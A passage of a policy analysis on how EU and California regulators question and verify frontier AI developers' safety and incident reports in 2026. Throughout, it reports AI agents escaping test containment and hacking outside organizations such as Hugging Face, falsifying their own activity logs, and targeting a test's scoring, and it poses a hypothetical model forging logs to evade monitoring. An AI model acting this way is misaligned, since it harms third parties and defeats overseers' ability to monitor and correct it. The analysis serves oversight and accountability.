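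A company that received an August letter therefore seems to have risked more at first by answering falsely than by answering late. This is useful to reviewers, because a developer's written answer now carries legal risk. By contrast, when Anthropic gave METR a mistaken answer about training pressure in 2025, the only obvious consequence was embarrassment.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect. Virkkunen confirmed the requests to Euractiv, which published the story on August 26. The Mondaq note dates them to August 29, which can't be right if Euractiv had already reported them.

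A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission repeated the figure on September 1, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026). Most of the companies received questions about copyright, so the figure is not a count of those asked about dangerous models.

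Reports differ on how many companies received each set of questions. Euractiv and the Mondaq note say "more than 30" companies received the copyright questions alone. But Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies received safety questions and another 20 or so received copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures add up to roughly the Commission's total, so "more than 30" probably covers both groups.

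#### Questions about copyright and training data

The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model. Euractiv reported that many had published only a sketchy summary or none. The Commission wrote to developers that had not published the required form or had not answered its informal questions, and asked how they complied with EU copyright rules.

Much of this is a check for completeness, but the requests show that the office compares what companies have published with what the law requires and follows up on gaps.

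#### Questions about safety

The safety requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered four subjects:

- How they protect a model and the buildings that house it, so that neither a person nor an AI system can steal the model.
- How much access they give to outside evaluators.
- What they do with safety recommendations from outsiders.
- How they monitor the use of a model after its release.

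The security questions also covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. This was an obvious question because several developers had lost control of models during tests a few weeks earlier.

Some of this information should already have been in signatories' Model Reports. The office may have found those reports not detailed enough, or it may have wanted comparable answers from every recipient. It also sent requests to Chinese companies, according to TVN24. Developers that haven't signed the Code, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, may have given the office much less information before then.

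The question about recommendations is particularly useful because nobody can answer it by testing a model. Suppose an outside evaluator told a company in March that its monitoring missed one attack in five, and the company released the model in April without changing anything. The model's test scores would be the same if the evaluator had never warned the company. An official who asked for the recommendation and the company's response could learn how seriously the company takes criticism, and could ask for supporting records.

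Developers' answers about theft are as hard to verify from the text alone as the security claims in a Model Report. The Commission has not disclosed whether it asked for outside security reports or internal records of attempted intrusions.

Virkkunen said the Commission also sent companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work. She said advanced models are increasingly hard to assess and that evaluators need expertise and enough time. Officials can compare a developer's outside tests with this guidance, whereas BIS had no stated expectation to compare them with in January 2024.

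The Commission declined to name the recipients until October. On October 9, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, cash.ch reported in *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She suggested that industry warnings about AI wiping out humanity could be partly marketing, but added that a company shouldn't release a system it considers very dangerous. A regulator needs to test alarming claims as carefully as reassuring ones, since a developer can profit from either.

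### Further questions about escaped models

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, held a special meeting with Virkkunen on October 9. According to the European Commission, the panel discussed recent losses of control, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems. Punto Informatico reported that Virkkunen mentioned incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent model evaluators. The incidents at evaluators are awkward for the Commission, which wants more outside evaluation, because an evaluator that can't contain a model adds to the risk it is trying to measure.

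Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. OpenAI's case concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's concerned a model that had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during tests. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent requests for information.

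The AI Office sent the same two companies a second round of questions in November. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon on November 9 that companies had answered the first requests, which covered their safety measures, outside experts and monitoring. The office had then sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions "last Friday" (November 6), according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*.

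The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* supports this order of events. It reports that the panel contributed questions about the incidents after its October 9 meeting, which would have been too late for the August letters. The October news stories most likely describe the August requests, because the speech they quote lists the subjects of those requests: security, external evaluation and monitoring.

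| Sent | Recipients | Subject | What is public about the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 24 | About 20 companies | Copyright rules and summaries of training data | Little or nothing |
| August 24 | About 10 developers of the most advanced models | Security, outside evaluators, response to recommendations, monitoring after release | Companies replied, and the office was analyzing the answers on November 9 |
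| November 6 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Every escape from containment, effects in the EU, changes made afterwards | No answers reported by early December |

In November, the AI Office asked the companies to list all cases in which a model had breached containment, say whether any had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessments and in their safety and security practices.

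The last question comes closest to the work of a technical reviewer. A developer's case for releasing a model may depend on the assumption that its tests are safely isolated. If a model escapes, that assumption was wrong, and the company should be able to show which part of its risk assessment it rewrote. An official could then compare the old and new versions, as METR did with Anthropic's revised sabotage report, and ask why if nothing had changed.

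#### Why the office learned of some incidents from the press

Virkkunen confirmed in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office. But the office still lacked an overview of the incidents, and it had learned of some from the press. It wanted to know how many there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe.

That admission matters because incident reports are supposed to reach the office first. Developers may still have followed the rules, which are looser for near misses. A company might decide that an agent visiting a forbidden website without doing any damage fell below the reporting threshold. A journalist could also have found a case before the report was due.

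Another explanation, Virkkunen said, is that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, stricter deadlines won't help much, because the deadline runs from the day the company learns of its model's involvement. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. A company that never ran such a search could honestly tell the AI Office that it knew of no incidents. The office would need to ask how the company had looked for incidents, as well as how many it had found.

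### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to the incidents the AI Office asked about, Constantin reports. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models were in internal tests when they broke into other organizations' systems.

A Commission official gave Euronews a different reading, which Punto Informatico quotes. The official agreed that the Commission won't apply the rules during the test phase, but said the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official believes happened with Hugging Face.

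The Commission's reading has some support in the law. As Hardwareluxx points out, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. The reading also makes practical sense, because otherwise a company could keep its most dangerous model in testing indefinitely and owe the EU no explanation when the model damaged someone else's computers.

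The lawyers can reply that nobody intended to test these models on Hugging Face. Both companies meant to keep their tests isolated, and an accident is not obviously a real-world test. The exemption also depends on whether the model is on the market, so harm to an outside organization doesn't automatically end the exemption.

The timing causes a deeper problem for the Commission because a duty to contain a model is useful only before the model escapes. If the rules start to apply at the moment of escape, the Commission can require the developer to report the incident and repair the damage, but it will have trouble penalizing the weak precautions that came earlier. Penalizing them would mean applying the rules to the test phase.

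It must also show an effect on the EU market. Hardwareluxx reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and found that they had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or packages, so the effect on Europe is not obvious. Punto Informatico reports that agents also attacked European sites in some of the incidents, which would be a stronger basis for showing an effect. The November question about effects in the EU could help the office settle this.

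The Commission treats all versions from one large training run as a single model. If the agents in a test ran on a new version of a model that was already on sale, the Commission could also argue that the exemption had ended when the first version went on the market. Whether this argument works would depend on unpublished details about how the companies trained the models.

The August requests have a clearer legal basis. They concern how a company protects, evaluates and monitors its advanced models in general, and the AI Act clearly covers models that companies have already released. A developer could answer all of the questions without accepting that the law applies to a failed test. OpenAI and Anthropic reported their incidents, but that doesn't settle whether the law applies either, because a cautious company may report something it doesn't think it has to.

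No EU court has decided the question. Punto Informatico expects that the Commission's broad reading could lead to its first legal fights with the companies. Such a fight would probably start with a developer refusing to answer and then challenging the fine. As long as companies answer voluntarily, the Commission can collect the information without defending its reading in court.

### Results by early December 2026

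The AI Office has not announced an evaluation of any model under Article 92. In September the Commission was building its own secure test environments so that it wouldn't have to rely only on developers' information, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this but declined to discuss particular model versions. The office may have run smaller tests on publicly available models without announcing them. A demanding test of a dangerous model would be hard to run responsibly before it had a secure environment, especially after that summer's escapes.

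The AI Office has not announced a formal investigation either. Euronews and some other outlets used the word "investigating" in October, but The Star described requests for information as a preliminary step before a possible investigation. On November 9, Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possibility. Until then, the office had been gathering information, which it can do without suspecting a company of wrongdoing.

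The Commission also has not published a decision that a developer broke the safety rules, or used those rules to order changes to a model or impose a fine. The nearest thing to a finding is the reported judgement that OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents were insufficient. If the report is accurate, someone at the office read the documents closely enough to decide that they didn't answer its questions. But "insufficient" could mean that pages were missing or that the evidence didn't support the companies' explanations. Only the second judgement would require examining the evidence, and the Commission has not published its reasons.

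Virkkunen's statement that the office was analyzing the August answers is better evidence that a review was under way than Gina Raimondo's promise in Washington, because it came from the responsible commissioner after the companies had replied. It doesn't show how deeply the staff examined the answers or whether they wrote down their conclusions. Ten companies' answers on four difficult subjects could easily take more than two months to assess properly, so the lack of a result by November isn't a sign of neglect.

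On November 23 the AI Office briefed the scientific panel on its first enforcement actions. The panel also discussed where to begin its own work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. Two days later the Commission published the three subjects it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about in November. It could publish a similar summary of its conclusions, including which answers it accepted and which it sent back, without the details that would help an attacker or a competitor.

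## What does California's emergency office do with the reports it receives?

California law requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to review every critical safety incident report from frontier developers. BIS's proposed rule didn't require the agency to review the reports it received, and the EU's Code of Practice doesn't require the AI Office to do so. But Cal OES doesn't appear to have announced that it has received any incident reports, and one of its officials testified that no incident report was required for the Hugging Face attack. The law also gives the office no express power to question a developer.

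### Two confidential submissions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to send Cal OES two kinds of document.

An incident report describes a "critical safety incident", a legal term for a few kinds of serious event, most of which involve actual harm. SB 53 requires these reports from every frontier developer, meaning any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The developer must report to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be the police, so Cal OES might not learn of the most urgent cases until the 15-day report arrives.

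The second document is a summary of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. Companies can use a new model internally, for example to write software, long before anyone outside can try it. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model contributes to it by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

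Only "large" frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, have to send these summaries. They are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells Cal OES in writing.

SB 53 sets no minimum content for a summary and doesn't require the developer to send the full assessment. OpenAI was running its models internally when they attacked Hugging Face, so a careful summary would have discussed the risk of agents escaping from a test. But the law doesn't define "internal use", so a company could argue that testing a model doesn't count.

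Developers publish their other main SB 53 documents themselves. A large developer must post a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and every frontier developer must post a transparency report when it releases a new model. Large developers' transparency reports also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. No agency has to approve these documents. Developers can redact them to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

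| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who receives it | Must an agency review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES | Yes |
| Summary of internal-use risks | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Cal OES | No express duty |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed yearly; changes published within 30 days | The public | No |
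| Transparency report | Every frontier developer | By the release of a new model | The public | No |

According to the California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed risk assessments of internally used models from the bill's public disclosure requirements and instead required developers to send confidential summaries to Cal OES.

### What happens after a report arrives

Developers submit both documents through a secure online portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Members of the public can also use the portal to report incidents.

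SB 53 requires the incident form to give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could fit all this on one page. It doesn't have to explain the root cause, attach any evidence or describe what it has changed since. If it learns more, it may file an amended report but doesn't have to, whereas signatories of the EU's Code must send regular updates and a final report.

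#### Who can see it

Cal OES must protect reports about internal use from unauthorized access and limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The rule is sensible because these reports might describe how a model got around a company's monitoring. But if the office applies it too strictly, the person reading an incident report might not see the same company's risk summaries, which would be among the most useful documents to compare it with.

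SB 53 allows Cal OES and the attorney general to pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. CalMatters, a nonprofit news outlet, reported in December 2025 that legislators and the governor would receive the reports, but the law does not require this.

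The same provision doesn't mention the summaries of internal-use risks, so it is unclear whether Cal OES could, for example, send a worrying summary to CAISI and ask its specialists whether the company's reasoning made sense.

Both kinds of submission are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist can't use that law to obtain them. Lawmakers explained in SB 53 that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption covers the documents, and SB 53 doesn't expressly prohibit Cal OES from announcing how many it has received.

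#### What "review" means

Under SB 53, Cal OES "shall review" incident reports from developers and "may review" those from the public. The law doesn't set a deadline for the review, specify what an official should look for, or require the office to record a judgement or tell the developer the result. A thorough technical review would satisfy the law, but an official who only confirmed that a report had the four required items and filed it could also plausibly claim to have reviewed it.

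Suppose a developer discovers on March 3 that a model it uses for programming has been writing false entries in its activity logs to evade the company's monitoring. If this shows a material increase in catastrophic risk, the report is due by March 18. The official who receives it could look up the company's latest risk summary. If the company had judged the risk acceptable because its monitoring would catch such behavior, the official would have found a serious flaw in that argument without testing anything.

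The official would also want to know how long the model had been falsifying its logs and whether the company had looked for the same behavior in its other models. Those questions are harder to answer from the documents, so someone would have to examine the company's records. SB 53 doesn't expressly allow Cal OES to demand those records, require answers to written questions, inspect the company or test the model.

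Cal OES can still ask developers for information, and a developer that wants a good relationship with the state may well reply. METR learned a great deal from Anthropic through voluntary requests. But a company with something to hide could decline, and the office would then have to rely on the attorney general, who enforces SB 53. The AI Office has had formal powers to demand information since August 2026, and BIS had them in 2024.

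#### When a report could go to Washington instead

Cal OES may also designate federal laws, regulations or guidance as a substitute for California's incident reporting rules. The federal standards must be at least roughly as strict as California's, but they don't have to require reports to California. A developer that declares its intention to follow the federal standards, and meets them, complies with SB 53's incident reporting section, so Cal OES might never receive its reports.

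This option would spare companies from reporting the same event twice. It would also mean that a developer that chose to follow voluntary federal guidance under SB 53 and then failed to do so would be breaking California law.

### Did the Hugging Face attack meet the definition?

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Pho (2026) quotes his testimony in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, a story for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack clearly falls outside three of them.

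| Kind of incident | How the Hugging Face attack compares |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | A cyberattack by AI agents, but no reported harm on the scale the law describes |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody reported an injury |
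| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The loss-of-control category covers only "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". A model that escapes and breaks into another company's servers does not meet this part of the definition unless someone is killed or injured as a result.

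Deception is harder to judge. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. SB 53 makes an exception for an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability. Mission Local describes the law more narrowly, as covering only incidents outside an evaluation, which would rule out anything in OpenAI's test.

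Cal OES could reply that the agents seemed focused mainly on how the test's scoring system worked, so it isn't obvious that they meant to defeat OpenAI's monitoring. The law also requires behavior that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", but doesn't explain how to measure an increase. Hacking a company to cheat on a test is alarming, but it falls far short of $1 billion in damage. Snow's conclusion is defensible, though a reasonable official could have reached the opposite one.

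The timing is more troubling, because Snow testified 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings about what the agents had done. Cal OES may have had private information by then, but it hasn't publicly explained how it applied the deception category. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident wasn't reportable.

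According to Mission Local, SB 53 also didn't cover the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or an earlier case in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

#### How the gap arose

According to the California State Assembly analysis, a late change to the bill limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". This makes reporting simpler, because a company can usually tell more easily whether someone has been hurt than whether a failure might have been catastrophic. But it also excludes many near misses, from which a regulator could learn about a weakness before anyone is hurt.

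A signatory of the EU's Code must report the theft of a model's weights to the AI Office within five days. In California, a developer must report such a theft only if it leads to death or injury, or fits another part of SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. The law's whistleblower section has a wider definition, which also includes thefts that cause property damage or loss.

The harm requirement also weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a developer lost control of a model and expected it to injure someone the next day, SB 53 might not require a warning until after the injury, unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. Other laws might require an earlier warning, and most companies would presumably call the authorities anyway, but an emergency agency would want to know about such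 a case early.

### Lowering the threshold

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California would have been better off with his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. He told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack because it had several triggers for state involvement. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the bill would also have let the state start setting up mandatory audits.

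When Newsom signed the narrower law, SB 53, he said it "strikes that balance" between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive (Governor of California, 2025). After the attack, his spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

That defense is only partly right. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The law has no regular procedure for revisiting the definition of a critical safety incident.

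Governor Newsom moved closer to Wiener's position on September 18, when he asked in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) for advice on amending state AI laws, including by widening the definition to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents". OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, also wants a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information.

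#### How would Cal OES sort more reports?

A lower threshold would probably bring in many more reports. California alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If each of those cases had required a report, Cal OES would have had to read more than 80 from one company. Some might describe an attack on a hospital's network, and others an agent that only opened a forbidden web page.

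Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie guide to SB 53, that California's early choices, including how it triages incident information, will shape how it manages AI risks for years. They expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious, and want the state to ensure that government receives enough information about the serious ones.

Cal OES first has to decide which reports to read closely. The form's four items are a poor basis for that decision, because a short statement may leave out whether the model is still running or how many outside systems it reached. Cal OES could add questions about both to its form. SB 53 specifies what the form must include and doesn't expressly limit it to those items, although a developer might refuse to answer the added questions.

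Officials also need a way to connect related cases. Three companies might each report that an agent escaped through the same flaw in widely used testing software. Each report might look minor alone, but together they would justify an urgent warning to every developer. Cal OES could easily miss the connection if each company described the flaw in its own words and a different official read each report. A standard list of causes would help, as long as companies could also explain cases that didn't fit it.

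Reports from the public need separate treatment. Many will probably describe problems such as a chatbot's bad advice, which aren't critical safety incidents. But the victim of an attack might report it before the developer knows that its model was responsible. Cal OES can choose not to review public reports. That would save time, but the office would lose its main independent check on whether developers are reporting what they should.

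Faster reporting also makes reports harder to sort. In November, an expert panel convened by Newsom recommended wider incident reporting and a 48-hour deadline, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Cal OES would hear about emergencies sooner, but a company often won't know the cause after two days. The office would then need later updates, which SB 53 currently leaves to the developer.

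### What Cal OES has disclosed

Cal OES doesn't appear to have published how many incident reports or risk summaries it has received, or commented on their quality. Mission Local reports that at the August hearing, seven months after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

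A lack of incident reports would be hard to interpret, since there may have been no incidents that met the definition. The risk summaries would be a better test of compliance because they are due even when nothing goes wrong. A large developer that kept to the three-month schedule would send about four in 2026. But developers can choose their own schedules and don't have to publish them, so outsiders can't tell how many summaries Cal OES should have received or whether any are late.

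Starting on January 1, 2027, SB 53 requires Cal OES to send the Legislature and the governor an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The law doesn't explicitly require publication. No report had appeared by August 2026. The State of California's register entry, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed the due date and no filing, and Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* page listed no report on frontier AI. Cal OES has listed earlier reports on earthquake warnings and school cybersecurity on that page, so the AI report will probably appear there too.

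Cal OES must anonymize and aggregate the information in the report and leave out details that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Anonymity may be difficult with so few frontier developers. If the office describes a single incident in which agents attacked another company, readers may guess whose agents they were. To avoid this, it might describe incidents so vaguely that nobody can learn much from them.

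If Cal OES reports that it reviewed no critical safety incidents in 2026, readers won't know from that alone whether developers sent nothing or sent reports that the office decided didn't qualify. Cal OES could publish the number of submissions alongside the number of confirmed incidents. It could also publish the number of risk summaries it receives, which SB 53 doesn't require it to mention in the annual report.

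## How does California check that developers' reports are true?

California doesn't routinely check whether frontier developers' reports are true. If someone gives the state a reason to doubt a report, the attorney general can investigate and take the developer to court. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The caption of his complaint cites two general laws, not SB 53.

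### What SB 53 lets the attorney general punish

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not misstate whether they follow their published safety frameworks, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

A large developer can face a penalty for four kinds of violation, which the law firm note Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) lists:

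- It doesn't publish or send a document that SB 53 requires.
- It makes a prohibited statement.
- It doesn't report an incident that it has to report.
- It doesn't follow its own framework.

The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek it, in a civil lawsuit, so Cal OES can't fine a company that doesn't submit its risk summary. The penalty also doesn't apply to smaller frontier developers, even though the law also forbids them to mislead people about catastrophic risk.

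For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, a $1 million fine for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is at least 3%. The total could still be large if a court counted many violations. For example, if a company left out a promised safeguard for 90 days, a court might count that as one violation or as 90.

The duty to follow a framework makes a company's promises enforceable. If a developer's framework says outsiders will test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, the developer breaks the law by skipping the tests, even if the model turns out to be harmless. But the duty requires little of a company that promises little, and a company can drop a promise by publishing a new version of its framework with a short explanation.

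### How an investigation starts

SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general to check whether each company follows its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office says it monitors the AI industry's compliance with California law, but it hasn't explained how.

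Whistleblowers can report things that no public document would reveal, such as a promised test that nobody ran. SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish covered employees who give information to the attorney general or a federal authority, according to a California Legislature analysis. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer is endangering the public or has violated SB 53, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The employee can report anonymously.

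The protection covers employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers must tell these employees about their rights every year. The law doesn't cover contractors or former employees, so someone who resigns to speak freely may lose its protection.

Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue but can win only a court order and attorneys' fees, according to *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Regulatory Oversight. The order could stop the retaliation without replacing lost pay, although other state whistleblower laws still apply.

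The public can't obtain whistleblowers' reports under the state's public records law. The attorney general must produce an annual report starting on January 1, 2027. If it includes the number of whistleblower reports, it would at least show whether employees are submitting them.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Outsiders can also compare a company's public documents with its conduct. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that the release violated OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI disputed the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

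OpenAI had classified the model as its first with "high" cybersecurity risk. At that level, its framework calls for safeguards meant to keep a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that a model needs those safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company conceded that its framework was ambiguous on this point and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It said its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests.

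Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. It also thought OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

A lawyer could determine what the framework required by reading it, but deciding whether the model had long-range autonomy would take a technical review of OpenAI's evidence. A reviewer would want to know how long the test tasks were, how the model scored, and whether any of the internal experts disagreed. Unlike the Midas Project, the attorney general could demand records of this in an investigation.

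The good-faith exception might also protect OpenAI from a penalty for claiming that it had complied, if its reading of the framework was reasonable but wrong. The company could still be liable for not following the framework, which is a separate violation.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. It doesn't appear to have announced any action over the release since then. The state may have accepted OpenAI's explanation, may still be investigating, or may never have looked into the complaint.

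### The OpenAI subpoena and lawsuit

California responded much more visibly to the Hugging Face attack. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30. His office announced the subpoena the next day in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026).

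The subpoena covered the attack on Hugging Face and other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI and its models. The California Department of Justice didn't publish the questions, and it didn't mention SB 53 in its announcement. Bonta said developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to make sure their models don't carry out cyberattacks, including during testing. He also asked anyone with information about similar incidents to come forward.

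OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that fifteen other states, led by Iowa's attorney general, were also seeking information from the company about the attack.

#### What the state received

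Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta's office also said that OpenAI hadn't answered the office's "detailed questions" about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

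OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed technical and independent reports. He also said California's lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

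If the state's account is right, METR learned more from Anthropic, which had invited it, than California learned from OpenAI with a subpoena. This isn't very surprising, since Anthropic wanted a credible review, while OpenAI could expect the state to use its answers against it in court. The lawsuit should help, because the state can now ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce documents and can question its employees under oath.

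The investigation did produce one useful comparison between OpenAI's private answers and its public disclosures. OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to the state but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The discrepancy doesn't prove that OpenAI lied. The company was still reviewing its models' past activity, and some of the cases may have been too minor to publish. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 cases are OpenAI's own count, not confirmed cyberattacks. An examiner would need a description of each case to judge whether the public account was misleading.

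#### Why the state used general laws

The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safety practices. The state alleges that the company promised closely monitored tests in secure environments, yet in the weeks before the attack ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

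These allegations resemble violations of SB 53, but the caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state can challenge a misleading claim about testing without showing that it concerned a catastrophic risk. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a community shares, and California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing threatens anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet.

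Using SB 53 would have been harder. A Cal OES official had already testified that the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, and the state would have had to tie OpenAI's statements to catastrophic risk or show that the company had broken its published framework. The state may be able to use a violation of SB 53 to support its Unfair Competition Law claim, because that law also covers "unlawful" practices.

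The penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are much smaller, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The state would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single serious violation. But the state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. For a company of OpenAI's size, those orders could matter more than the penalties. No court has ruled on the claims.

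### Is disclosure without verification worth much?

Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks SB 53 would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal law. Because the law doesn't require outside verification, the group expects the state to enforce it only in fairly egregious cases. The law also doesn't require developers to reduce catastrophic risks they discover. Governor Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough".

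Defenders of disclosure usually argue that it is a first step that produces evidence for stronger rules later. The group accepts part of this argument, because published frameworks and test results let independent experts criticize what companies do. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, the Midas Project could make a specific allegation because OpenAI had published both its framework and a safety report. Under SB 53, if OpenAI broke its promise, it may also have broken the law.

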